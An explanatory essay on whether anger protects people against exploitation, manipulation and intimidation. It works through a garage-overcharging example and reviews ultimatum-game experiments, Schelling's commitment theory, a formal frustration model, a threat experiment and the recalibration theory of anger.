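# Does anger protect against manipulation and intimidation?

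## What would it mean for anger to be a safeguard?

Anger is a hostile response to a perceived wrong or slight by another agent. Psychologists call it approach-oriented because it pushes a person toward the offender, whereas fear pushes a person away. Many people think anger protects them by helping them notice wrongs, making others afraid to provoke them, and stopping them from giving in. Others think anger mostly gets people into trouble. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have each studied parts of the question, usually with humans in mind.

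The claim that anger protects people combines several claims, as an ordinary dispute shows. A woman leaves her car at a garage after being quoted 200 for new brakes. When she comes back, the bill is 520. The mechanic tells her that the extra work could not wait, that any responsible driver would have wanted it, and that she can't have the car until she pays. He says this loudly while other customers watch, and she gets angry.

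Her anger might help with detection, by making her see the bill as a wrong rather than an unpleasant surprise. The prospect of anger might also have deterred the mechanic beforehand. If he had expected a scene, he might have charged her 200 in the first place. And now that the bill is on the counter, anger might help her hold firm instead of paying the extra 320 just to get out of the room.

A person can have any of these protections without the others. Many customers know that a garage is cheating them and pay anyway. A man with a reputation for shouting may get honest bills all his life and yet be bad at spotting a dishonest one. Another customer may firmly refuse to pay a bill that is correct.

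Experiments have also found that detection and firmness can vary separately. *Effects of Concomitant Benzodiazepines and Antidepressants Long-Term Use on Social Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Garcez and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which a single dose of oxazepam, a sedative, made people refuse unfair offers of money less often, though they still judged the offers unfair. In Fernandes and colleagues' own study, 13 long-term users of sedatives and antidepressants refused more offers, including fair ones, than 13 unmedicated people did. With so few participants, no random assignment, and a medicated group that was also more anxious and depressed, this is weak evidence about the drugs. But the two groups rated the offers' fairness almost identically, so here too one could not have inferred the refusals from the ratings. Evidence for one protection is therefore not evidence for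 the others. A study showing that angry people win concessions, for example, doesn't show whether they are good at noticing when someone is cheating them.

### Three kinds of bad treatment

The mechanic is also exploiting her if he takes a larger share of the joint gain than she would accept if she were informed and free to refuse. The repair does produce a joint gain, since she gets working brakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that exploitation can leave both parties better off, and that most philosophers think the wrong in such cases lies in the unfairness of the terms. So telling her that she is better off with the brakes fixed does not answer her complaint.

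The remark about responsible drivers is an example of manipulation, which means influencing someone by bypassing or distorting their judgement, as by deception, false urgency or guilt. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The pressure accounts exist because most people call nagging, sulking and guilt trips manipulative, even though these often involve no trickery.

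Keeping the car is intimidation, which means getting compliance by threatening harm. The border between intimidation and manipulation is blurry. The garage case is clearer than one example in the encyclopedia, in which a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. It is unclear whether the doctor's displeasure counts as a threatened harm.

The distinctions matter because a defence against one of these can be useless against another. To resist exploitation, the customer needs to know the going rate and be willing to lose the deal, ideally because there is another garage nearby. That willingness doesn't help if the mechanic has convinced her that the old brakes were about to fail, because she will pay gladly. To resist manipulation, she needs to check her own beliefs by calling another mechanic, looking at the worn parts, or taking a night to think. Checking is little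 help against intimidation, where she may already understand the situation. She then needs a way to bear the threatened harm, such as a spare car, or to make the threat risky for the mechanic, such as a witness or a regulator.

Anger could plausibly make someone willing to lose a deal. It seems less likely to protect against manipulation, because people can't get angry about a trick they don't notice, and some manipulators want their targets angry. When someone is being intimidated, anger that outweighs her fear may help her stand her ground, or it may get her hurt.

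The source of the anger also matters. Anger at the bill itself is integral to the customer's decision, while anger she already felt about a parking ticket is incidental. Only integral anger carries any information about the mechanic, so incidental anger could make her refuse an honest bill as readily as a padded one.

### The ultimatum game

Much of the evidence on holding firm comes from the ultimatum game, a laboratory game that works like a much simpler version of the garage example. One player, the proposer, offers a split of a sum of money. The other player, the responder, ends the game by either accepting the split or rejecting it, which leaves both with nothing.

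Suppose the sum is 10 and the smallest unit is 1. *A New Solution Concept for the Ultimatum Game* draws this version as a tree with eleven branches, one for each offer from 0 to 10, and each branch forks into "accept" and "reject". The standard prediction comes from working backward from the end of the tree. A responder who cares only about money accepts an offer of 1, because rejecting it would leave her with 0. She accepts every larger offer for the same reason. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to offer more than 1, so he keeps 9.

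Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, point out that the game has another stable outcome, in which the responder refuses anything below half and the proposer offers half. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Reasoning backward from the end of the game rules it out, because a money-seeking responder's threat to refuse anything below 5 is a bluff. If she actually received an offer of 4, she would take it, whatever she had resolved beforehand.

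She lacks a credible threat, which is one that the other side believes she will carry out even though doing so would leave her worse off. "Five or nothing" is credible only if the proposer believes she would turn down 4 and get nothing.

A commitment device binds an agent in advance to do something it would otherwise prefer not to do when the time comes. For example, a customer can commit to spending no more than 200 by bringing only that much in cash and leaving her bank cards at home. Some theorists think a quick temper works the same way.

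People do not play as the backward reasoning predicts. Proposers typically offer around 40% of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20% about half the time. These figures have held up well. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. Schank and Miller, summarising several such pooled analyses, put the mean offer at 41.5% and the mean lowest offer responders will accept at 27.1%. The most common offer is an even split. Fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth of the sum or less, although the theory predicts that all of them will be.

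Results vary widely around these averages. Among the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues discuss, a group in Peru dividing 160 dollars offered 26% on average, and a group in Japan dividing 50 dollars offered 51%. Responders also reject less often as the sum grows. The median sum in the pooled experiments was 10 dollars, so the rejection rates are weak evidence of how often people would turn down an offer if a month's wages were at stake.

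Refusals might matter because they can make low offers less profitable than even splits. If half of all responders reject an offer of 2, a proposer who makes that offer hoping to keep 8 can expect only 4 on average. An even split, which responders almost never reject, brings him 5. So even a proposer with no interest in fairness does better by being generous, as long as responders are likely to refuse low offers. It is harder to tell how much actual generosity comes from this calculation. According to Oosterbeek and colleagues, proposers are commonly thought to have some taste for fairness and also to expect that small offers may be rejected.

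In a one-off game, the responder who refuses gets none of this benefit. She loses her 2, and any caution the proposer learns helps the next person he meets. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) told their 19 participants that they would play each partner once and that no partner would learn how they had treated the others. Refusing could not get them a better offer later, but they still rejected low offers.

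### Is it anger that refuses?

Rejecting an offer does not by itself show that a participant was angry. But participants in such games often report that they rejected a low offer because it made them angry. Hagen and Rosenström (2016), in *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*, likewise cite studies in which low offers raised anger. In a study by Sanfey and colleagues, participants divided 10 dollars with a computer and with partners they believed were human. They rejected offers of 1 and 2 dollars more often when they thought the offer came from a person. The amounts were the same in both cases, but participants had someone to be angry at only when they believed their partner was human.

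Sanfey and colleagues also scanned participants' brains and found that those with stronger activity in the anterior insula during unfair offers rejected more of them. This is at best suggestive evidence of anger in particular, because the same region also responds to disgust, pain, hunger and thirst.

Other experiments fit the idea that people are reacting to how someone has treated them. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, responders were offered a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves, and could see the proposer's alternative. They rejected the offer most often when the alternative was an even split. In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, participants rejected more unfair offers from a group of proposers they expected to be generous than from a group they expected to be stingy. This second result is a problem for relying on anger to detect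 mistreatment. If a sense of grievance depends on what a person thinks is normal, a customer who has only known bad garages may feel none, and lowering people's expectations would be an easy way to keep them from getting angry.

### The case that anger is mostly friction

A sceptic can take all these numbers as evidence against anger. People reject about one offer in six, and each rejection leaves two people with nothing when both could have had something. The customer who storms out of the garage has no car, pays for a taxi, and faces the same bill in the morning. On this view anger blocks deals that would otherwise go through, and people remember the time it got them a refund but forget the deals they lost because of it.

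The sceptic adds that anger clouds judgement. Perhaps the quote said "from 200" and she was too furious to reread it. Feelings about something unrelated may also affect the decision. *Music-induced Mood Biases Decision Strategies during the Ultimatum Game* reports that two groups put in different moods by music responded differently to unfair offers. The result is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance and appeared after the experimenters had excluded the most lopsided and the perfectly even offers. An unpleasant mood is also not the same as anger. Still, music has no bearing on whether an offer is fair, and if it can change how often people refuse, a parking ticket probably can too.

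A manipulator can also provoke anger deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics includes inducing an emotional state that makes a course of action seem more appropriate than it is. If a mechanic gets his customer to scream at him in front of a full waiting room, he turns a dispute about his bill into one about her behaviour. The sceptic concludes that a calm person who knows the going rate, and has decided in advance what she will pay, gets whatever protection is available without any of these disadvantages.

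Counting rejections can't decide between the two views, because a responder who turns down 2 both resists a stingy proposer and loses 2. On detection, the safeguard view needs anger to make people more accurate, so that they catch more real wrongs without also seeing wrongs in honest bills. If angry people object to more of everything, or if incidental anger produces as many refusals as integral anger, that would support the friction view. On deterrence, the safeguard view would gain support if others offered better terms once they knew a person was quick to anger. If they retaliated or took their business elsewhere, that would support the friction view. Averages may mislead, because on the bargaining account that Hagen and Rosenström describe, an angry threat is credible only from someone with enough physical strength or attractiveness relative to the other party. The same temper might therefore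 protect one customer but not another.

To test whether anger helps people hold firm, an experiment should lower their anger without changing their judgement of fairness, then measure whether they concede more. It should also count the deals they lose by refusing. An angry customer will nearly always look well protected next to someone who pays whatever anyone asks. A stricter test compares her with a calm customer who knows that brakes cost 200 and decided beforehand to pay no more. If the calm customer does just as well, anger is one route to protection, and probably one with large downsides. But if she gives in as soon as the mechanic raises his voice, anger was providing something that knowledge and a plan did not.

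## How can a tendency to get angry make a threat credible?

Even if the mechanic never raises his voice, the calm customer may struggle to convince him that she will pay no more than 200. Suppose that doing without her car while she contests the bill would cost her 400 in taxis and lost time. The disputed part of the bill is only 320, so once he presents it, she does better to pay. If the mechanic knows this, he has no reason to take her decision seriously. A customer with a bad temper might refuse without comparing the two amounts. If the mechanic knows that about her, he may decide that the extra 320 isn't worth trying for, and she gets an honest bill without having to shout.

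### The advantage of binding oneself

The argument goes back to *An Essay on Bargaining*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. The seller knows his limit, so she has no reason to believe him if he calls 16,000 his final offer. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself, because a seller who can see this has to take 16,000 or lose the sale.

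Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats that would hurt both sides, such as a threat to bump a car that won't give way. The driver doesn't want to carry out the threat, either before the event or after, but he has a reason to commit himself to it, because if the threat works he never has to act on it. He could stake his reputation on it, sign a contract, or delegate it to an agent who is paid for carrying it out. He could also pretend to want revenge so badly that the damage doesn't matter to him, though Schelling thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

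In Schelling's best-known example, a man knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets 10 dollars. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. The man is an extortionist, and the argument applies whether or not the person making the threat is in the right. A temper could therefore help a mechanic collect a padded bill, just as it could help a customer resist one.

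Schelling's essay mentions revenge only in passing. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made emotion the main subject in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, also an economist, devoted a book to the idea, *Passions Within Reason* (1988). An emotion can guarantee a threat by removing the option of backing down, just as the bet guaranteed the buyer's offer. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) credits both men, among others, with arriving at this theory independently. He compares a hothead to a hijacker wearing explosives that will go off at the slightest jolt. The hijacker's threat is credible if people believe he might be unable to prevent the explosion, even if they think he wants to live.

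Prospect magazine recounts one of Frank's examples, in which a farmer's neighbour lets cattle stray into the farmer's wheat. A lawsuit would cost more than the damage, so a farmer who only considers costs cannot convincingly threaten to sue, but one who is known to be hot-headed can.

A far-sighted farmer might also sue, reasoning that one expensive lawsuit will protect his wheat for years. As Collins (2012) summarizes his view in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank replies that people give too much weight to immediate costs, and the lawyer's fee is due before the lawsuit saves any wheat. Anger is useful because it is also immediate, and it pushes the farmer to sue. Collins thinks Frank gives too little credit to calculation, which can sometimes produce the same result without any emotion.

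### What the argument needs

The farmer's temper can protect his wheat only if the neighbour knows about it. Pinker illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks. It plans to announce the machine on Monday, but an American bomber sets off before then, so the machine can't deter the attack. Similarly, a customer who pays politely and becomes furious on the drive home gives the mechanic no reason to hesitate next time.

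The anger also has to lead to the costly act. A neighbour who has watched the farmer shout three times without calling a lawyer will learn to put up with the shouting. When deterrence fails, anger that leads to action can be very expensive. According to Pinker, Frank pointed out that Britain could have given every Falkland Islander a Scottish castle and a pension for life with the money it spent retaking the islands from Argentina in 1982.

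Faking has to be hard, or calm people would put on the same display and soon nobody would believe it.

Finally, the other side must still be able to back down. Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where it refers to the last opportunity anyone had to prevent a collision. A commitment works by leaving that chance with the other party. It fails if the other party has already acted, so Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to do the thing before anyone could make the threat. The mechanic did roughly this when he carried out the extra work without telephoning first. He can still reduce the bill, so the customer's anger may still influence him. But if his employer sets the prices and has gone home, he can't reduce it, however angry she gets.

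Schelling also noticed that the house buyer's trick fails if the seller is so enraged that she keeps the house out of spite. A buyer who expected this would not make the bet in the first place. So a temper may help people resist take-it-or-leave-it offers, like those every responder faces in the ultimatum game, as well as make threats of their own.

### Frustration in numbers

Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, built a mathematical model of such situations, in which one player moves and the other responds. They took the idea that people become aggressive when they unexpectedly fail to get something they care about from psychology. In the model, a player's frustration is the payoff she expected at the start minus the best payoff she believes she can still get, or zero if the difference is negative.

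Frustration in this sense depends on what a person can still get, so bad news frustrates her only when she can't make up the loss. A customer who expected to pay 200 and sees a bill for 520 isn't frustrated if she can have the extra charge removed just by asking.

Frustration then changes what she wants. A player without it cares only about her own money. A frustrated player also places a negative value on the money of whoever she blames, so that each action is worth

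own payoff − θ × frustration × the other player's payoff

Here θ (theta), which is zero or higher, measures how prone she is to anger. In this simplest version of the model, all of her frustration turns into hostility. In other versions, she is hostile only to the extent that she blames the other player for what he did or for what he intended.

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game over a sum of 10 expects 5 but is offered 2. The most she can now get is 2, by accepting, so her frustration is 3. Accepting would leave the proposer with 8, so it is worth 2 − θ × 3 × 8, or 2 − 24θ, to her. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so she rejects the offer if θ is greater than 1/12.

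Now suppose she had expected only 2. The offer is no worse than she expected, so her frustration is 0 and accepting is worth 2. She accepts, however hot-tempered she is. Expectations between 2 and 5 give intermediate results:

| Payoff she expected | Frustration at an offer of 2 | Value of accepting | She rejects if θ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 − 24θ | 1/12 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 − 16θ | 1/8 |
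| 3 | 1 | 2 − 8θ | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | no value of θ is enough |

Someone who wants to exploit a hot-tempered person can therefore lower her expectations beforehand instead of having to calm her down. The mechanic might mention by phone that brakes on this kind of car usually come to about 500. An employer might tell new staff that nobody gets a raise in the first three years. Battigalli and colleagues make the same point about their responder: the more resigned he is to a low offer, the less likely he is to reject it. This would also explain why refusals in *Expect the Worst!* depended on what participants expected.

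The model ties anger to what people expect, though, which can differ from what they think they are owed. A tenant may be certain her landlord will keep the deposit and still be furious when he does. Battigalli and colleagues accept that people also get angry about unfairness that doesn't harm them. They contrast their model with Rotemberg's and Akerlof's, in which people get angry when someone breaks a norm. If those models are closer to the truth, the mechanic has to change what the customer thinks is a fair price as well as what she expects to pay. That is probably harder, but people who hear often enough that something is normal may come to think it fair.

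### Does a bad temper pay?

Battigalli and colleagues also worked out what happens when the first player anticipates the second player's anger. In their main example, Ann can split the money evenly, so that she and Bob get 2 each, or make a greedy offer that gives her 3 and him 1. Bob can reject the greedy offer, but then both get nothing. If Bob's θ is at least 1/3, there is an equilibrium in which Ann splits evenly because she knows that Bob expects an even split and would be angry enough to reject the greedy offer.

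Bob's temper makes the better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. However hot-tempered he is, there is a second equilibrium in which Ann is greedy, Bob expects her to be, and he accepts. He expects 1 and gets 1, so he isn't frustrated.

The paper's general result is more favourable to anger. In two-player games of this kind, a responder prone to anger never ends up with less money, in equilibrium, than one who cares only about money. But the proof assumes that Ann knows how hot-tempered Bob is and that the two have correct expectations about each other. If neither player chooses at random, these assumptions mean that Bob never becomes frustrated. Many real refusals probably come from people who have misjudged each other, and the result doesn't cover those cases.

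Bob's temper can also hurt a third person. In another example from the paper, Ann chooses between a plan that gives Bob 1 and Darryl 3 and a plan that gives them 2 each. She earns 7 from the first plan and 6 from the second, so she would normally pick the first. But Bob can wreck the first plan. If he would get angry enough to do so, Ann picks the second instead, and Bob gains 1 at Darryl's expense.

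Anger protects forgiving people less. Suppose Bob only gets angry at bad intentions and is sure that Ann meant to be fair. He will treat a greedy offer as a slip and accept it, so Ann has no reason to avoid greedy offers. A mechanic who says the computer must have added an item to the bill by mistake is hoping for a customer like Bob. The model makes the strong assumption that Bob never changes his mind about what Ann intended, whereas a real customer would start to wonder after the second mistake.

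### An experiment with threats

If anger depends on expectations, making a threat can make a person more willing to carry it out. Suppose a responder announces that she will refuse anything less than half. If she thinks the proposer believes her, she now expects 5, where she might otherwise have expected 2. An offer of 2 would then make her angry, and she might refuse it even if she was bluffing when she made the threat.

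Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, tested this idea with 294 participants at Virginia Tech. In each round, Player 1 could either share 20 dollars on terms that favoured Player 2 or grab 10 dollars more for herself. In one version, sharing gave 7 dollars to Player 1 and 13 to Player 2, while grabbing gave them 17 and 3. After a grab, Player 2 could accept what was left or punish Player 1 by reducing both payoffs to zero. Punishing cost Player 2 between 1 and 5 dollars, depending on the version. Participants kept the same role for 20 rounds, played with a stranger in each round, and were paid for one round picked at random.

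In half of the 16 sessions, Player 2 could send Player 1 a message of up to 140 characters. Half of the rounds used a longer game in which Player 1 had to grab twice to get the extra money, and Player 2 could write only after the first grab.

Player 1 shared 58.2% of the time in sessions with messages and 40.8% of the time in those without. Just over half of the messages were threats such as "if you grab, I will punish". In the shorter game, Player 1 shared 65.8% of the time after a threat and 46.4% of the time after any other message. When Player 1 grabbed, players who had made a threat punished her 43.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for players who had written something else.

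Threats worked fairly well, although more than half of the players whose threats failed did not carry them out. It is less clear whether threatening made players more willing to punish, because they chose whether to threaten, and those who threatened more also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair offers. The gap between 43.1% and 17.7% may therefore reflect a difference in willingness to punish that existed before any threat was made. Across all games, Player 2 punished about 30% of grabs whether or not messages were possible.

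The players' stated plans are better evidence, because every Player 2 gave one before Player 1 moved, including those who never had to act on it. In the shorter game, the average stated chance of punishing a grab was 45% with messages and 38% without. Player 2s were also more likely to punish a grab if they had expected Player 1 to share. The frustration model predicts this pattern, but someone who cares only about money would have little reason to let the earlier expectation matter, since it no longer affects what anyone can earn.

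Anger is a plausible explanation for these results, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers asked about anger only in a survey at the end. Participants who reported more anger had punished more often, but people may also carry out threats because they dislike going back on their word. Earlier evidence on whether people follow through is mixed. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), a previous version of the paper, mentions several experiments in which threats or demands worked, and one by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which participants carried out their threats in only one of the five cases where the occasion arose.

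The effect of cost on punishment counts against the picture of the angry person as someone who cannot stop. In the shorter game without messages, Player 2 punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost 1 dollar and only 8% when it cost 5. Player 1 seems to have anticipated this, sharing 68% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. Battigalli and colleagues' formula allows for this pattern, because a larger sacrifice requires a larger θ. But Pinker's hijacker explodes without weighing what he would lose. If ordinary anger rarely leads people to punish when it costs them 5 dollars, the anger of a customer facing 400 dollars in taxis and lost time may not deter much, unless real grievances make people much angrier than laboratory ones do.

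### People who only look angry

A person who could look hot-tempered without being so would get the benefits of a temper without the drawbacks, but the display would stop working if too many people faked it. Suppose a proposer has 10 to divide with a responder who looks ready to explode. If she is really hot-tempered, she will refuse an offer of 2, and if she is faking, she will accept it. Offering 2 earns the proposer 8 from a faker and nothing from a hot-tempered responder, while an even split earns him 5 from either. He does better on average by offering half as long as more than three in eight angry-looking people are really hot-tempered.

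As long as the share of real hotheads stays above that level, mimics get the same even split as everyone else who looks angry. Below it, proposers go back to offering 2, which mimics accept and hotheads refuse. Mimics therefore do at least as well as hotheads, and sometimes better. Unless faking anger is difficult or has some drawback, it would probably spread until nobody took an angry face seriously.

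Pinker thinks the body makes anger hard to fake. Real anger uses facial muscles that people can't move at will, and it brings flushing and trembling, which come from the same involuntary systems that control the heartbeat. Once most people show their anger like this, someone who never shows any emotion seems to be hiding something. Pinker admits that the theory is unproven. Frank argues, in Collins's summary, that the signs of an emotion must be hard to copy, because people still rely on them and would have stopped if copying were easy.

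Collins is not convinced, and points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Anger may be no harder to fake than trustworthiness. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe their own experiment, in which a trained actress's angry face made an extreme demand more persuasive.

Anger can still deter even if some people fake it. In the example above, the deterrent survives with up to five mimics for every three hotheads. Frank also argued that honest people and cheats can coexist, because people become more careful as cheats become more common. The same could be true of real and faked tempers. If most angry customers were bluffing, mechanics would start to wait them out, and the bluffers would give themselves away by paying. This works best where people meet repeatedly or hear about each other, but in those settings, as Collins suggests, reputation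 may account for most of the deterrence. A customer passing through a strange town has only her angry expression to rely on, and the mechanic cannot check whether she means it.

### When both sides are angry

So far only one party has had a temper, but Schelling also considered what happens when both sides can bind themselves. He imagined two people bargaining by post, each able to sign a final offer that nobody can withdraw. If the buyer signs for 16,000 and the seller for 19,000 before either letter arrives, there is no sale, even though both would have accepted 17,500.

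Trying to outdo the other side's commitment can also make a conflict more dangerous. In one of Pinker's examples, protesters lie down on a railway line and the driver has to stop. The company then tells the driver to set the train moving very slowly and walk beside it, so that he can't stop it and the protesters have to move. Next time the protesters handcuff themselves to the rails, and the company sends a short-sighted driver who might not see them in time to stop.

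Dufwenberg and colleagues considered whether a threat might backfire by making its target angry. In their case, Player 1 resents the threat and grabs out of spite, and Player 2 then punishes her. They proved that this cannot be an equilibrium unless players choose some of their actions at random. If Player 2 foresees this, he expects to end up with nothing, so the grab can't disappoint him, and he will accept the few dollars that are left. The proof applies only if people foresee each other's behaviour correctly, and angry people often don't. Suppose two former business partners each expect 7 out of 10. An even split leaves each of them with a frustration of 2, and by the formula, either would rather destroy the whole sum than accept the split if θ is above 1/2. In the experiment, about 15% of games ended with both players getting nothing, and this proportion did not change noticeably over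 the 20 rounds.

When both sides can commit themselves, whoever commits first has the advantage. Schelling advised anyone who might face a threat to show obstinacy before the other side makes the threat, because afterwards it is too late. A reputation for anger can show obstinacy in time, but an outburst usually can't, because it comes after the offence. By the time the customer loses her temper, the mechanic has named his price in front of a full waiting room, and if he is proud as well as greedy, he may find it hard to lower it.

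## Did anger evolve as a way of bargaining for better treatment?

An outburst that comes too late to change a bill might still lead to better treatment next time. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009), in *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, proposed that anger evolved for roughly this purpose. In their recalibration theory, anger is a way of bargaining that works by getting other people to give more weight to the angry person's interests.

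The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Anger*, the researchers' own short account of the theory, says people can bargain by threatening to harm someone or to withdraw benefits. The customer at the garage could threaten to report the mechanic to a regulator, which would harm him, or to take her car elsewhere from now on, which would deprive him of her business.

Frank's hot-headed farmer gains because he can't back down. If anger is for bargaining, it should instead subside once the other person shows he will behave better. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017), in *The grammar of anger*, point out that a sincere apology usually ends anger even without compensation. They add that anger leads to arguments far more often than to violence, and that angry people who become violent tend to start with threats and stop if the other person gives way.

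### The welfare trade-off ratio

Anger is supposed to change the other person's welfare trade-off ratio, the weight he gives someone else's interests compared with his own. If the mechanic's ratio toward the customer is 1, he weighs her losses as heavily as his own gains, and if it is 0, he gives them no weight.

Suppose his ratio is 1/2, and he is thinking of closing early with her car still locked inside, which would cost her 100 in taxis. He counts her 100 as 50, so he closes if closing early is worth 60 to him and stays open if it is worth only 40. Now suppose she was furious the last time he did this, and his ratio has gone up to 3/4. He counts her 100 as 75, so he stays open in both cases.

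She can't observe his ratio, but she can work out an upper limit for it. If he closed early for something worth 10 to him, he can't have counted her 100 as more than 10, so his ratio is at most 1/10. If he did it for something worth 80, his ratio could be as high as 4/5. According to the theory, she gets angry when his ratio seems lower than the one she feels entitled to. Each person has different ratios for different people, and perhaps for different stakes. Sell and colleagues mention that someone might treat a friend as an equal over a parking space but not over a promotion.

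### What makes people angry

This predicts that the more an offender gained from hurting someone, the less angry the victim should be. Sell and colleagues tested this and related predictions in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Romania, India, Turkey and the villages of the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

In one story, a classmate pushes in front of the participant at a pay phone, and the participant misses a bus. The classmate needed the call to avoid losing a winning lottery ticket, worth either 1,000 dollars or 5 dollars in the American version. Participants were angrier when the ticket was worth little. The samples ranged from 86 people in Turkey to 328 in Romania, and the effect size, *d*, ranged from 0.39 in Romania to 1.15 in the United States. (A *d* of 1 means that the group averages were one standard deviation apart.)

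Sell and colleagues read 63 Shuar adults similar stories in which a visitor borrowed a cooking pot or a chainsaw without asking. The women were angrier when the visitor had gained little (*d* = 0.98), but the men were not. The researchers suspect that they misjudged the men's story, because the "small" benefit was firewood, which the Shuar need for cooking. That may be right, but they only thought of it after seeing the result.

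In another story, a prankster puts a slug in the participant's lunch. Participants were much angrier if he had known whose lunch it was, with *d* between 0.63 and 2.6 in the five countries tested. Other participants imagined that they had angered someone and rated possible excuses. They preferred to argue that the harm was small, that they had gained a lot, or that they hadn't known whom they were hurting. People imagining themselves as the victim found the same excuses calming. These effects were very large, with *d* as high as 8, partly because each person rated opposite excuses side by side.

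The mechanic can make these excuses by telling the customer that the delay was only an hour, that he would have lost the whole afternoon otherwise, or that every customer is charged the same. If the last excuse works, a garage that overcharges everyone will provoke less anger per customer than one that singles out one person, even though it does far more harm. Anger would then be better at detecting personal disregard than at detecting exploitation.

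The main findings held up when other researchers repeated the study in Brazil. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, gave translated versions of the stories to 225 people, three quarters of them women. The value of the lottery ticket had a moderate effect (*d* = 0.55), and being the prankster's chosen victim had a large one (*d* = 1.37).

Their averages also show which information produced these effects. On a scale from −3 (much less angry) to +3 (much angrier), learning that the ticket was valuable lowered people's anger by 0.86 points, while learning that it was nearly worthless lowered it by only 0.04. People had probably already assumed that the queue-jumper had no good excuse. In the prank story, learning that the prankster had chosen them raised people's anger by 1.67 points, while learning that he hadn't chosen them barely changed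 it.

Righi and Silva Júnior also tested whether anger depended on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others strategically) and psychopathy. If anger depends on how well people think others should treat them, narcissists should be especially easy to anger. None of the researchers' specific predictions about these traits came true, but more narcissistic people reacted more strongly to learning that the prankster had chosen them, which fits the recalibration theory better than their original prediction. Machiavellian people also reported larger increases in anger in the prank story, although the abstract mentions only narcissism. The details of the story affected anger much more than personality did. But the personality questionnaire was short and didn't work well in this sample, so the study may have missed real differences.

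### Other explanations

Sell and colleagues argue that their results count against equity theory, which holds that anger is a reaction to unequal outcomes. If you lose 5 and the offender gains 5, the gap between you is 10, but if the offender gains only 2, the gap is 7. Equity theory therefore predicts more anger in the first case, but participants were angrier when the offender gained less.

The recalibration theory explains plain overcharging less easily. When the mechanic adds 320 to the bill, he gains exactly what the customer loses. This shows only that his ratio is no more than 1, meaning that he doesn't care about her more than himself, and she never expected him to. The same is true of a proposer in the ultimatum game who keeps 8 instead of 5, yet low offers make people angry. Defenders of the theory could reply that 320 may matter more to her than to him, or that lying about the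 repair shows disregard in another way. Sell and colleagues themselves think that equity plays some part in anger, and claim only that it can't explain how people react to one-off harms like those in their stories.

They also doubt that people simply learn from their culture what to be angry about. Observers tend to think that offenders who choose victims at random deserve more punishment, but the victims in these experiments were less angry when the offender had chosen them at random. If anger merely followed social norms, one would expect victims to agree with observers.

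Some psychologists reject the idea that anger is an evolved program. Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Sell and colleagues cite as a dissenter, argues that people construct emotions using concepts they learn from their culture. The experiments don't settle this. Participants imagined being wronged and reported how angry they would be. People everywhere have reason to work out who cares about them, and they might reach the same conclusions through ordinary reasoning, without a mechanism that evolved for the purpose. The results are therefore good evidence about what provokes anger but weaker evidence about its origin. The experiments also didn't measure whether an offender treats someone better after seeing them angry.

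### Who gets angry

If anger evolved for bargaining, people with more bargaining power should get angry more easily. Sell and colleagues tested this in 2009 with American university students. They measured the students' upper-body strength on weight-lifting machines and compared it with their answers to questions about anger, fighting and the use of force, according to Pacific Standard's *Putin's Pecs*.

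Stronger men got angry more easily, had been in more fights, felt entitled to better treatment and said they won more of their conflicts. Hagen and Rosenström note that strength did not predict these things in women, but attractiveness predicted all of them except fighting. The researchers had expected this because they think attractive women had more power to give or withhold benefits in the small groups in which humans evolved. Stronger men also favoured military force more, although their own strength would not affect the outcome of a war. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology sees this as a sign that anger is adapted to a world in which disputes were personal.

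These are correlations, so strength may not be what makes the men angry. A man who likes confrontation may also like lifting weights. And when people stop arguing with a short-tempered person, he may think he has won.

American students are also an unusual group, but there is some evidence from elsewhere. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, stronger people had a reputation for being angrier, and Hagen and Rosenström cite similar findings from other non-Western groups. The Aka result is useful because it relies on what other people said about each person.

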